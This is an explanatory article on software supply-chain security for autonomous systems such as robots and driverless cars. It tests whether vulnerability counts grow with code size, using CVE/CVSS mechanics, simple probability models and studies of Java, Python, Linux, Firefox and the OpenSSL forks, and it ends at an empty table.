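# Code size and security in autonomous systems: vulnerabilities in third-party libraries, language runtimes and machine-learning frameworks

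## What software does an autonomous system run, and how are its flaws recorded?

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, a drone or an AI agent that operates a computer, senses, decides and acts without a person approving each step. The teams that build these systems write a small part of the software and take the rest from elsewhere, including the operating system, the programming language's interpreter, the libraries for images and arithmetic, and the framework that runs the neural network. Some of that software contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to break a security guarantee, such as the guarantee that a stranger cannot run commands on the machine. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of US research workshops, warned that autonomous systems rely on a deep supply chain outside their builders' control and inherit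 the vulnerabilities of their components.

People often claim that the more code a system depends on, the more ways there are to attack it. Testing this claim requires knowing what the code is, how people measure it, and how a flaw gets onto a public list.

### One camera frame

A small warehouse robot that finds boxes with a camera might run Linux and a Python script that uses PyTorch.

The camera sends each frame over a USB cable as a compressed JPEG image. A camera driver in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, which manages hardware and memory) collects the packets into a block of memory. OpenCV, a computer vision library, then passes the compressed bytes to an image decoder, which works out the colour of every pixel. The decoder reads the image's width and height from those same bytes. If it fails to check those numbers, it can write past the end of the memory set aside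 for the picture.

The pixels are now in an array managed by NumPy, Python's main numerical library, and the script rescales them. PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, converts the array to its own format and runs it through the layers of the neural network. On a robot with an Nvidia graphics chip, PyTorch uses Nvidia's libraries and driver for most of the arithmetic. The network outputs a list of boxes and their positions. Throughout this process, the standard Python interpreter, CPython, runs the script that calls the libraries. Finally, the robot maker's control code reads a position and sets the speed of the wheels.

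The sizes below are orders of magnitude for the complete source code, tests included.

| Layer | Example | Who writes it | Lines of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control code | The robot's own scripts | The robot maker | Thousands |
| Language runtime | CPython and its standard library | Python's core developers | Hundreds of thousands in C, at least as many in Python |
| Machine-learning framework | PyTorch | Meta, other companies, volunteers | Millions |
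| Numerical library | NumPy | Volunteers and grant-funded developers | Hundreds of thousands |
| Image library and decoders | OpenCV | The OpenCV team and outside contributors | About a million or more |
| Kernel and drivers | Linux | Mostly employees of technology companies | Tens of millions |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, described a simpler structure with three layers: the application's own logic and trained model at the top, the framework in the middle, and building blocks such as OpenCV and NumPy at the bottom. They pointed out that application developers often never see the lower two. Their scheme leaves out the interpreter, the kernel and the drivers, which the robot also needs in order to move.

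A driving system has the same layers, with much more software on top. Haque, Erfan and colleagues (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles*, examined three open-source systems: Autoware, Baidu's Apollo, and comma.ai's openpilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead while a person supervises. All three combine C++ with Python and need middleware, software that carries messages between the parts that perceive, plan and steer. Autoware uses ROS, a widely used robotics package, and its successor ROS 2; Apollo and openpilot have their own middleware. The researchers scanned 2,271 source files in Apollo, 913 in openpilot and 630 in Autoware's core repository.

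### Lines of code as a measure

The number of files is a poor measure of a program's size because files vary widely in length. Among the openpilot C and C++ files that a scanner flagged, the shortest had 10 lines and the longest had 16,827. Most studies therefore count lines of code, usually in thousands (KLOC).

Two people can count the lines of code in the same program and get quite different totals. One may include blank lines, comments, generated code, copies of other people's libraries stored in the same repository, or tests, which never run on the finished product. The common counting tool cloc reports blank lines and comments separately from code, but it counts tests and most generated files unless the user tells it to skip them.

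Xiao and colleagues used cloc to count more than 887,000 lines in TensorFlow 1.2.1, more than 590,000 in Torch7 (a forerunner of PyTorch) and more than 127,000 in Caffe 1.0. The paper gives one total per framework and does not separate tests or generated code, so the figures show scale but don't support much finer comparison. They date from 2017, and developers have since largely abandoned Caffe and Torch7.

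The code in a repository also differs from the code on a machine. Most of the Linux source consists of drivers and support for particular processors, and a robot's kernel includes only a small part of it. Counting the full source inflates the robot's total and makes the rest of its code look small by comparison. Nvidia's closed libraries lead to an undercount instead, because outsiders cannot count their lines.

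Under any sensible rule for counting lines, the robot maker's own code is a tiny share of the total. If the maker wrote 3,000 lines and the rest of the installed stack has five million, its share is 0.06%.

### Direct and transitive dependencies

A dependency is software written by others that a program needs in order to run. The robot's script imports PyTorch, so PyTorch is a direct dependency. Installing PyTorch also installs Jinja2, a library for filling in text templates that is best known for its use in websites. Jinja2 needs MarkupSafe, a small library that makes text safe to place in a web page. Both Jinja2 and MarkupSafe are transitive dependencies of the robot. Its maker didn't choose them and may never have heard of them.

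The usual Python package of OpenCV includes compiled copies of other projects, among them the video library FFmpeg. A tool that reads only the names of installed Python packages will miss these copies.

As with lines of code, the number of dependencies depends heavily on how they are counted. Xiao and colleagues reported 137 dependencies for Caffe, 97 for TensorFlow and 48 for Torch. Caffe is the smallest of these frameworks but has the highest count, which is not comparable with the other two. They counted Caffe's dependencies with ldd, a Linux tool that lists every shared library a compiled program loads, including those that other libraries bring in. For TensorFlow and Torch, they counted the modules named in import statements, which name only direct dependencies. For Apollo, Haque and colleagues reported a dependency base of over 1,500 libraries.

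### How a flaw gets onto the public lists

Xiao and colleagues looked for flaws largely by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many malformed inputs and watching for crashes and hangs. One flaw they described was in NumPy's function for padding arrays. When the function received an empty array, a variable went negative and the loop never ended. A specially made sound file could hang a sample TensorFlow program that classifies street noises. In this kind of attack, called denial of service, the attacker stops the program from working but steals nothing.

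Whoever finds a flaw normally reports it to the developers and asks for a CVE number. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list that gives each reported vulnerability its own identifier. The non-profit MITRE runs the list with sponsorship from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Authorised organisations, many of them software vendors, issue the numbers. The NumPy flaw was assigned CVE-2017-12852. According to *CVE* (Rijo, 2026), the list had 321 entries in 1999 and now has over 300,000.

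A CVE record usually also includes a CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number, which identifies the type of mistake. CWE-835 is a loop that cannot end, and CWE-120 is copying data into a buffer without checking that it fits. One CWE type can cover thousands of CVE records.

Then comes a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer answers eight questions, among them whether an attacker can strike over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how badly the flaw harms secrecy, integrity and availability. A formula converts the answers into a number. Take a flaw that anyone on the network can easily trigger, with no account and no help from a user, and that stops the program completely but does nothing else. In version 3.1 of the system:

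- impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60
- exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- score = 3.60 + 3.89, which rounds up to 7.5, or "high"

Suppose a second scorer decides that the attacker must already have access to the machine. The first 0.85 becomes 0.55, exploitability drops to 2.52, and the same flaw scores 6.2, or "medium". For a library like NumPy, either score is defensible because the access an attacker needs depends on the program that uses the library.

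Scorers disagree in practice. For the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), three security specialists scored a random sample of vulnerabilities, with two specialists assigned to each. The two gave identical sets of answers for 8 of the 69 vulnerabilities they completed (12%). Different sets of answers can produce the same score, so agreement on the score was probably somewhat higher. The specialists did not score vulnerabilities for a living, and NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and double-check every score. Still, the number of "high" flaws a study counts depends partly on who scored them.

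### The national database in late 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the National Vulnerability Database, which copies each new CVE record within about an hour. Analysts then "enrich" the record by adding the weakness type, a severity score, references, and a machine-readable statement of which product versions have the flaw. The version statement takes them the longest. It allows a scanning tool to compare the software on a robot with the database and flag any known flaws.

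The analysts mostly kept up until February 2024, when the contract that paid for them lapsed. The Inspector General's office found about 13,000 records waiting in June 2024 and over 27,000 at the end of 2025. On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record (NIST, 2026). New entries still go into the database, but analysts give priority to three groups. *NIST Just Changed How It Tracks and Prioritizes CVEs* (Jha, 2026) lists these as flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a presidential order defines as critical. NIST labels the rest "Lowest Priority". It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter had supplied one, and moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Users can email NIST to ask for a particular record to be enriched.

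A flaw in a little-known robotics library may have a CVE number but no statement from NIST of which versions it affects. CISA stopped writing such statements in December 2024, so no other federal office provides them. A robot maker's scanner that relies only on NIST's database may therefore miss the flaw.

In August, NIST asked the public for ideas on rebuilding the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*), and it took comments until 13 October. It has also started building a system in which AI agents help with the enrichment. That system was the subject of NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) in September.

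The number of vulnerability records has exceeded forecasts. In May the Inspector General's office projected that the 2026 total would pass 60,000. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, and another tally had reached 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search for vulnerabilities, so it at least partly reflects more searching.

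CISA keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, for flaws that attackers have used. Federal civilian agencies must fix anything on it within two weeks. *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025* (heise online, 2026) reported that the catalogue, which opened in November 2021, had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, 245 of them added that year. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, tracks both this count and the number of CVEs. Its makers refuse to divide the first by the second to estimate the share of flaws that matter, because part of the rise in CVEs comes from more organisations gaining the right to issue them.

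### Exposure and attack surface

A system's exposure is all the flaws, known or unknown, that an attacker could use against it. Its attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can supply input.

Xiao and colleagues found another flaw, which attackers can exploit only where they can supply a BMP image. OpenCV's BMP decoder read the number of colours from the image file and copied that many entries into a buffer with room for 256. The researchers used a doctored image to overrun the buffer and open a remote command line on a computer running a Caffe sample program. Anyone could send such a file to a website that accepts uploaded pictures. The warehouse robot has the same decoder installed, but its camera produces only JPEG frames, so an attacker can't deliver a BMP file through the camera.

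Xiao and colleagues agreed that a directly connected camera greatly reduces the attack surface, but they did not think it removed the danger. An attacker might tamper with the sensor or, if the camera sends its pictures to a server, work out the protocol and send the server other data. They also named training data and ready-made models from outside as possible routes of attack. Even a robot that never goes online could therefore be exposed to attack through a trained model its maker downloaded.

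The claim under test is that exposure grows with the total amount of code a system depends on. The public lists provide only an indirect test, because they omit unreported flaws and include flaws, like the BMP one, that may be harmless on a given machine. A count of listed flaws can therefore overstate or understate the true exposure.

The weaker version of the claim is that, other things being equal, more code tends to mean more exposure. The stronger version is that exposure rises roughly in proportion to the number of lines. Something close to the stronger version must be true for an engineer to choose between two designs by counting their lines.

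## Why would more code bring more vulnerabilities?

Programmers make mistakes at a fairly steady rate. If that rate holds, a project with twice as many lines has twice as many bugs, as the blog post *Complexity is insecurity* (2009) argued. Only some bugs are vulnerabilities, but the number of vulnerabilities should grow with the code too. Bernstein (2007), in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, applied the same reasoning to a whole computer. If the computer has 10,000N words of code, with one bug in every N words, it has about 10,000 bugs, and presumably many of them are security holes.

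### The expected number of flaws

Bug rates differ between components, so the calculation takes one component at a time. Let Lᵢ be the size of component i in KLOC, and let dᵢ be its vulnerability density, here the number of exploitable flaws per KLOC. Then:

- expected flaws = d₁L₁ + d₂L₂ + d₃L₃ + …

The sum includes transitive dependencies. Cox (2019) pointed out in *Our Software Dependency Problem* that a flaw in an indirect dependency is just as bad for a program as a flaw in a direct one.

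The expected number is an average over many systems built in the same way. It also gives the chance that a particular system has any flaw at all. Suppose the density is 0.01 per KLOC, or one flaw in every 100,000 lines. Each line then has a 0.99999 chance of being sound. If flaws occur independently, the chance that 20,000 lines are all sound is 0.99999 to the power of 20,000, or 0.82. That is almost exactly exp(−0.2), and 0.2 is the expected number of flaws. The same shortcut works for any large program:

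- chance of at least one flaw = 1 − exp(−expected flaws)

The table applies both formulas to a robot whose maker wrote 20 KLOC and installed 5,000 KLOC in all. The density of 0.01 is illustrative. *A Bayesian Network Approach to Assess and Predict Software Quality* (2016) reported a higher density for the Tomcat web server, 0.07 published vulnerabilities per KLOC.

| Code counted | Size in KLOC | Expected flaws | Chance of at least one |
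|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's own code | 20 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Everything installed | 5,000 | 50 | Almost 100% |
| The reachable 2% | 100 | 1 | 63% |

Reachable code is code that input under an attacker's control can cause to run. The 2% is also illustrative.

Once the expected number of flaws passes about five, the chance of at least one barely changes. If the maker removed half of the installed code, the expected number would fall from 50 to 25, but the chance would still be almost 100%. To bring the chance below 10% at this density, the maker would have to cut the reachable code to about 10 KLOC.

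### Inherited privilege

The sum gives the number of flaws but not what an attacker can do with one, which depends mostly on the surrounding program. When the warehouse robot's script loads OpenCV, the library runs in the script's process, shares its memory and can open the same files and network connections. An attacker who takes over the image decoder can therefore change the box positions that the neural network outputs. If the process also controls the motors, the attacker can drive the robot.

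An Android app's libraries share its permissions, according to *Research on Third-Party Libraries in Android Apps* (2021), so an advertising library inside a map app can read the user's location. A flawed kernel driver is worse because it can give an attacker access to all of the machine's memory.

*Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) describes a possible attack on a browser user. An attacker emails a Gmail user a link to a page on Google's own site-hosting service. The page plays an audio file that exploits a flaw in libvorbis, a library for decoding sound. The attacker then controls the browser process that displays the page, and can read and send the victim's email, including replies to password-reset messages from other sites. This is possible because the decoder runs in a process with access to the victim's email, even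 though it doesn't need that access to decode audio.

A compression library gave attackers a similar opening in 2024. Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* describes how Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that the remote login service on a Linux machine was using too much processor time. He traced the problem to a backdoor that someone had planted in liblzma, a compression library that the service loaded. Most vulnerabilities are accidental, but code exploiting an accidental flaw in liblzma would have run with the same rights as the backdoor.

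### The attacker's advantage

An attacker needs one usable flaw, while the defenders have to close them all. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, put numbers on this. Imagine a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender with 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the defender has missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson's article gives 100,000 bugs and 10%. Those figures are ten times too high for the inputs, and the correct ones make the argument stronger.)

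If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, the attacker needs 100 helpers, or 100,000 hours of work a year, which is still a hundredth of the defender's effort.

Anderson's model also gives a reason to care about size even when a program almost certainly has at least one flaw. In a program a hundredth as large, with 10,000 bugs, each bug might take only 10 million hours to find because testers have less code to cover. The attacker still finds one a year, but the defender now finds 63% of the bugs in the first year and 95% within three, so the defender has probably fixed the one the attacker found.

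*The worst truism in information security*, an essay on defensive work, disputes the idea that attackers need only one flaw, arguing that defenders win when an attack costs more than it is worth, even if flaws remain. Defenders can watch for intruders, or divide a system so that an attacker has to chain several flaws. The formula supports the point about chains. If an attack needs a flaw in each of two separate layers, and each layer has a 63% chance of containing one, the chance that both do is 40%. But the robot's script and its libraries share a process, so only one layer separates the camera data from the script.

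AI tools may also be helping defenders catch up with attackers. In April 2026, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that its developers had found with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argued that attackers had benefited from bugs that only months of expert human work could uncover. If machines can find those bugs easily, defenders can find them too, and Mozilla's developers believe the number of bugs is finite. They warned, however, that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case new bugs might appear as fast as defenders find them.

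Researchers disagree about whether the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities runs out. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) reviews the dispute and sides with Spring and Illari, who saw no reason to think the supply is limited in practice. It also describes Ozment and Schechter's study of the OpenBSD operating system, in which reports of flaws in the original code became less frequent over seven and a half years. That decline fits a shrinking supply, but half of those flaws went undiscovered for at least 2.6 years.

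If the supply of vulnerabilities is finite, faster searching should favour defenders. Suppose AI multiplies both sides' testing hours in Anderson's example by a thousand. In a year, the attacker would find about a thousand bugs and the defender would find all but about 45 of the million. This assumes that developers fix what they find, that users install the fixes, and that the defender is well funded, like Mozilla. Many small libraries have no such defender.

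### Untested combinations and updates

Flaws also arise between components, so adding up the flaws in each one misses some. In *A Plea for Simplicity*, Schneier (1999) argued that every extra option, interface and interaction makes a system harder to analyse, and that interactions between separate systems matter too. A library's developers can't test every use of it. *Mir* (2020) gives the example of a library that turns stored data back into program objects. Only the developers of the program that uses it know whether the data will come straight from the network.

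Xiao and colleagues saw a mismatch of this kind in the machine-learning frameworks they studied, which sometimes decoded an image file differently from an ordinary image viewer. Someone checking training pictures in a viewer could therefore approve a picture that the neural network receives in a different form. Each decoder might pass its own tests, and the problem would appear only when people used both.

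The number of possible interactions in a program grows faster than its number of lines. *Complexity and Security*, a set of lecture slides, estimates that the mental effort of understanding a program grows roughly with the square of its length, because any line might affect any other. Dividing the program into modules reduces the number of interactions. A million lines have about a trillion possible pairings, but only about 1.1 billion remain if the lines are split into 1,000 modules that each expose 10 lines to the others. Well-separated libraries therefore add far fewer interactions than their size suggests. But a memory flaw can break this separation by letting one library overwrite another's data.

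Every dependency also brings updates to keep up with. If a robot has 100 dependencies and each gets a security fix every two years, its maker has to deal with about one fix a week. Missing a single fix can let attackers in. Cox recounted how the credit agency Equifax learned of a flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for web applications, in March 2017, the day after the Struts developers had published a fix. Equifax scanned its systems twice but missed a group of public web servers. In May, attackers used the flaw to get in through those servers, and over the next two months they stole data on 148 million people.

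Installing updates promptly also carries risk, because each one puts new code into the product. Cox recommended reading the changes and rerunning the tests before each upgrade. For a robot maker, that means checking that the machine still moves safely.

### When the assumptions fail

The worked example assumes that flaws occur at a similar density throughout the code and are independent of one another, that the reachable share of the code is known and typical of the whole, and that every component has the same privileges.

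Vulnerability density can vary widely. Google's Android team estimated about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of its C and C++ code and 0.2 per million lines of Rust, a language designed to prevent such errors (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). Density also depends on who writes the code. Bernstein's mail server, qmail, had 124,540 words of code and four known bugs. A 1998 version of its rival Sendmail had 232,188 words, and Sendmail's release notes listed hundreds of bugs across that version and two earlier ones. Bernstein wrote qmail and was not a neutral judge, but a twofold difference in size can't explain such a large difference in bugs. When densities differ this much, estimating a system's total vulnerabilities requires knowing the density of each component, not just the total number of lines.

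Flaws may also come in clusters, for instance when a programmer copies the same faulty check into ten functions. For the same expected number of flaws, clustering lowers the chance of having at least one. If the expected number of reachable flaws is one, clusters of ten lower that chance from 63% to about 10%. Clusters can also help defenders. Anderson suggested that if half of the security bugs were overflows of one type, a new compiler might remove all the overflows.

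The 2% for reachable code assumes that this code is typical of the whole, which it may not be. Attackers usually reach a system through code that interprets complicated input, such as an image decoder. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline for developers of the browser project behind Chrome, describes interpreting such input as hard to do safely. A function that does the same arithmetic whatever values it receives is more likely to be free of vulnerabilities. If the robot's reachable code has five times the average density of vulnerabilities, the expected number rises from 1 to 5 and the chance of at least one rises to 99%. But developers may test that code hardest, which could bring its density below average.

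If privilege differs between components, counting flaws gives the wrong ranking. Cox defined the risk of a dependency as the cost of each bad outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. In the same spirit, each term in the formula can include the reachable share of the component, rᵢ, and the average cost of a flaw there, cᵢ:

- expected harm = r₁d₁L₁c₁ + r₂d₂L₂c₂ + …

Isolating a library reduces the harm an attacker can do by exploiting it, but how much depends on what the system does with the library's output. Narayan and colleagues judged that an attacker who took over an isolated image decoder in a browser could at worst change how pictures look. In a robot that uses pictures to steer, the same attacker could still make the robot fail to detect an obstacle.

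### The weak and strong claims

The weak claim is that more code means more exposure, other things being equal. This follows almost directly from the formula, because a new component adds to the sum unless it has no flaws or no attacker can reach it. The condition "other things being equal" matters because some new code reduces the danger from old code. A few lines that check an image's dimensions can stop attackers from reaching a flaw in a decoder. Replacing a 500-line homemade decoder with a much larger, well-tested library may also leave fewer flaws.

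The strong claim, that exposure rises in proportion to the number of lines, holds only if flaw density and the share of code an attacker can reach are about the same in every system compared. Suppose an attacker can reach 2% of a 5,000 KLOC design and 40% of a 500 KLOC design. At 0.01 flaws per KLOC, the larger design has one expected reachable flaw and the smaller has two, so an engineer who chose the design with fewer lines would choose the one with more expected reachable flaws.

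The strong claim is more plausible for code that has equal privilege, such as an operating system's kernel. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) applied the argument to the trusted computing base, the part of a system whose failure would break its security guarantees. It includes all of the Linux kernel, because any code running in the processor's privileged mode can bypass security. They argued that as this code grows, the number of vulnerabilities is bound to grow with it. According to Heiser's *seL4*, a conventional kernel like Linux is typically about a thousand times the size of a microkernel, which leaves most services to ordinary programs. The microkernel would therefore need about a thousand times the density of reachable flaws to have as many of them.

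## How closely do vulnerability counts follow code size?

Larger files in a program are more likely to contain a known vulnerability, and larger projects tend to have more vulnerabilities in total. But the number of vulnerabilities per thousand lines can differ between projects by a factor of a hundred or more. An engineer can therefore pick the safer of two designs by counting lines only if both have about the same vulnerability density.

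Nobody knows all the flaws in a large program, so every study has to count something else. Some researchers count CVE records, which depend partly on how hard people have searched. Others count alerts from a static analyser, a tool that checks source code for risky patterns without running it, such as a database query built from unchecked input. An analyser applies the same rules to every project, but many of its alerts point to harmless code. In *Software Reuse Cuts Both Ways*, Gkortzis, Feitosa and Spinellis (2021) inspected 13 alerts by hand and judged that six could lead to real vulnerabilities and three could not. They were undecided about the other four.

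### Totals across many projects

The code-hosting company GitHub ran its static analyser, CodeQL, on every saved change to several thousand popular open-source projects over five years. Alerts rose in proportion to lines of code. According to GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021), a line written in 2020 was as likely to introduce a potential vulnerability as one written in 2016. GitHub applied the same rules to the whole period, so improvements in the analyser can't have hidden a change in that rate.

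This supports the idea that programmers make mistakes at a steady rate. But GitHub combined data from all the projects, so the average could be steady even if individual projects differ widely.

Gkortzis and colleagues compared individual projects by building 1,244 popular Java projects, downloading all their direct and transitive dependencies, and running the SpotBugs analyser on all the code. SpotBugs produced 828,315 alerts across 316 million lines of code, 78% of it from dependencies. The researchers then used a regression, which estimates how much each measurement contributes when the others stay the same.

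| Measurement | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 0.79 |
| Number of dependencies | 0.12 |
| Share of code from dependencies | 0.04 |
| Number of classes (Java's basic units of code) | 0.01 |

A coefficient of 0.79 means that a project one standard deviation larger than an otherwise similar project tends to have 0.79 standard deviations more alerts. The number of dependencies had a coefficient of 0.77 when the researchers tested it alone, but only 0.12 once they included lines of code. So projects with more dependencies have more alerts mainly because they have more code. On this evidence, ten small libraries and one large library of the same total length would bring similar numbers of alerts.

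Project sizes ranged from 1,231 to 3.6 million lines. An ordinary regression gives the largest projects a lot of weight, so the result may describe small projects less well.

Gkortzis and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.62 between the number of dependencies and the number of CVEs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they counted only the CVEs in a project's dependencies, and adding a dependency could raise that count but never lower it. They also didn't control for size in this comparison.

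Their totals show 3.1 alerts per KLOC in code that the projects' developers wrote themselves and 2.5 in the dependencies. For a robot maker, this suggests that an inherited line is about as risky as one written in-house, at least for the kinds of mistake that SpotBugs detects.

The link with size is much weaker for small Python packages. Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Rindell (2021), in *A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI*, ran an analyser called Bandit on 197,726 packages from PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. They examined each package without its dependencies. Their model has this form:

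- expected alerts = a constant × lines^0.748

If alerts were proportional to lines, the exponent would be 1. With an exponent of 0.748, a package with twice as many lines has 1.68 times as many alerts. A package with ten times as many lines has 5.6 times as many alerts, which is 44% fewer per line.

Packages of the same size also varied widely in their number of alerts. In the fitted model, about 37% of packages with an expected four alerts based on their size have none, and others have far more than four. If alerts fell on lines independently and at the same rate everywhere, only about 2% of these packages would have none. The model's pseudo-R², a measure of fit that would be zero if size did not help predict the number of alerts, was only 0.14.

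Some of this variation comes from the habits of individual programmers. PyGGI, the package with the most alerts, had 2,589, all for catching an error and ignoring it. This is often poor style, but it may not affect security.

The Java and Python results can be reconciled by considering how many programmers contributed to each project. Most PyPI packages contain only about three to fifty Python files, so one programmer's habits can largely determine how many flaws a package has. The Java totals include dependencies, and the median project had about 125,000 lines. When a project combines code from many programmers, careful and careless work partly cancel out. A robot's complete software also combines code from many programmers, so size should predict its total number of flaws better than it predicts the number in any one library.

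### Files within one program

In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics as Indicators of Software Vulnerabilities*, Shin, Meneely and colleagues studied the Firefox browser, which had over two million lines of code, and the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, which had just over three million. They labelled a file vulnerable if developers had fixed a vulnerability in it after release. In the kernel, 194 of the 13,568 files met that definition.

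They then tried to predict the vulnerable files from one measurement at a time. A model using only the number of lines in each file flagged 87% of the vulnerable kernel files, but also 38% of the files with no known vulnerability. Since vulnerable files are rare, only about 3% of the flagged files were vulnerable, compared with 1.4% of all files. File size therefore gives a security team a better starting point than picking files at random.

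Large files also take longer to inspect. A second model used three measures of size and complexity and flagged 44% of the kernel's files. Those files contained 92% of the known vulnerabilities, but also 85% of the lines. A team that read 85% of the lines at random would expect to find 85% of the vulnerabilities, so most of the model's success came from the amount of code it flagged. The 92% figure is close to what a constant density of vulnerabilities per line would produce.

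A file's history was more informative. The researchers built another model from code churn, which is how often and how much developers had changed each file. In the kernel, the files it flagged contained 58% of the lines and 85% of the vulnerabilities, so their vulnerability density was about four times that of the other files. In the Firefox releases that the researchers reported in most detail, it was about five times as high.

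Code that changes often may have more vulnerabilities because each change introduces new mistakes, or because developers do most of their work on the parts of a program that attackers can reach. In either case, two files of the same length can carry quite different risks.

### Four releases of OpenSSL

Another way to test the claim is to follow one program as it grows, because reporting habits vary less within a project than between projects. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) compares the net number of C and C++ lines added in each of four releases of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, with the number of CVEs that release introduced. Ranks are in brackets.

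| Release | Net lines added | CVEs introduced | CVEs per KLOC added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9.8 (2005) | 23,174 (1st) | 28 (2nd) | 1.2 |
| 1.0.0 (2010) | 15,510 (4th) | 12 (4th) | 0.8 |
| 1.0.1 (2012) | 18,766 (3rd) | 33 (1st) | 1.8 |
| 1.0.2 (2015) | 22,236 (2nd) | 25 (3rd) | 1.1 |

The researchers reported a rank correlation of 0.8 and called it strong. A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists are in the same order, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The formula uses d, the difference between a release's two ranks, and n, the number of releases:

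- correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The differences are 1, 0, 2 and 1, so the sum of their squares is 6. With four releases, the published data give a correlation of 1 − 36/60, or 0.4, rather than the published figure of 0.8.

Even a correlation of 0.8 would be weak evidence with so few releases. Four items can appear in 24 different orders, and if size had no effect, every order would be equally likely. Four of the 24 give a correlation of 0.8 or more, and another four give −0.8 or less, so the chance of a result at least that strong in either direction is 8/24, or 0.33. For 0.4, the chance is 18/24, or 0.75. Even a perfect correlation in either direction has a chance of 2/24, or 0.083, so no result from four releases could meet the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

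OpenSSL 1.0.1 fits worst. This release introduced Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read servers' private memory. The flaw's discovery in April 2014 led many people to search OpenSSL's code, and Blessing and colleagues suggested this may partly explain the release's high count.

After Heartbleed, in 2014, the developers of the OpenBSD operating system copied OpenSSL to create LibreSSL, and Google's developers copied it to create BoringSSL. Both teams quickly deleted large amounts of code. Blessing and colleagues identified 59 vulnerabilities that were already in OpenSSL at the time of the split but that nobody reported until after July 2014, and checked whether each one was still in the two copies.

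- LibreSSL's developers had deleted 22% of the code, which removed 15 of the 59 vulnerabilities (25%).
- BoringSSL's developers had deleted 70% of the code, which removed 24 of the 59 (41%).

This is better evidence than the four releases because the vulnerabilities disappeared as a direct result of the deletions. The researchers concluded that vulnerabilities fell in line with the amount of code, which is true of LibreSSL but not of BoringSSL. If vulnerabilities had been spread evenly through the code, deleting 70% of it would have removed about 41. The deletion actually removed 24, so the code Google kept had about 3.4 times the vulnerability density of the code it deleted.

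Much of the code Google deleted supported outdated encryption methods that Chromium and Android didn't need. That code may have had fewer flaws, or people may have searched it less for them. A robot maker who removes unused code should therefore expect known vulnerabilities to fall, though perhaps by a smaller percentage than lines of code.

### Density from project to project

The ratio of vulnerabilities to code size varies most between separate projects. *Security of Open Source Web Applications*, by Walden, Doyle and colleagues, used one static analyser to examine 14 web applications written in PHP, including WordPress and the software behind Wikipedia. It covered one version a week from summer 2006 to summer 2008. The number of alerts per thousand lines of code ranged from 0 to 121.4 at the start and from 0.20 to 60.86 at the end, still a 300-fold difference.

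The program Photo Organizer had the highest figure, beginning with about one alert for every eight lines. Mistakes that common are unlikely to be independent, so the developers had probably handled input or output in the same unsafe way throughout the program.

The applications' combined code grew from 872,319 lines to 1,404,178, while the number of alerts fell from 7,750 to 4,628. If alerts had grown in proportion to the code, there would have been about 12,500. Alerts per line rose in eight of the 14 applications, so most of the improvement came from a few programs.

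The webmail program SquirrelMail shows how density can fall so quickly. In a single large change, its developers made the program safer by replacing its input handling and adding code to clean the data, and the number of alerts dropped sharply. After one later fix, the number stayed constant as the program kept growing.

CVE counts vary widely too. In *A Bayesian Network Approach to Assess and Predict Software Quality*, Stefan Wagner tried to predict the vulnerability density of Tomcat, the web server used as an example in the previous section. He started from published densities for several releases of Windows and Red Hat Linux and adjusted them using the results of a static analyser. He predicted 0.006 vulnerabilities per KLOC, or about one in the whole program. Tomcat's developers had published 11 of at least moderate severity, or 0.07 per KLOC, almost 12 times the prediction.

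Wagner suggested that Tomcat's density might be high because outsiders can reach almost all of its code, whereas much of an operating system is harder to reach. Another possibility was that smaller programs have higher densities. Ruohonen and colleagues' exponent is also consistent with this, although it describes alerts in Python packages.

The line-counting method also affects the density. Wagner used 151,509 lines of source code, but the same files have 306,675 lines in total. Using the larger number would halve Tomcat's density, which would still be about six times the prediction.

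The table shows the densities that these studies calculated from published vulnerabilities.

| Software | Vulnerabilities per KLOC | Lines counted |
|---|---|---|
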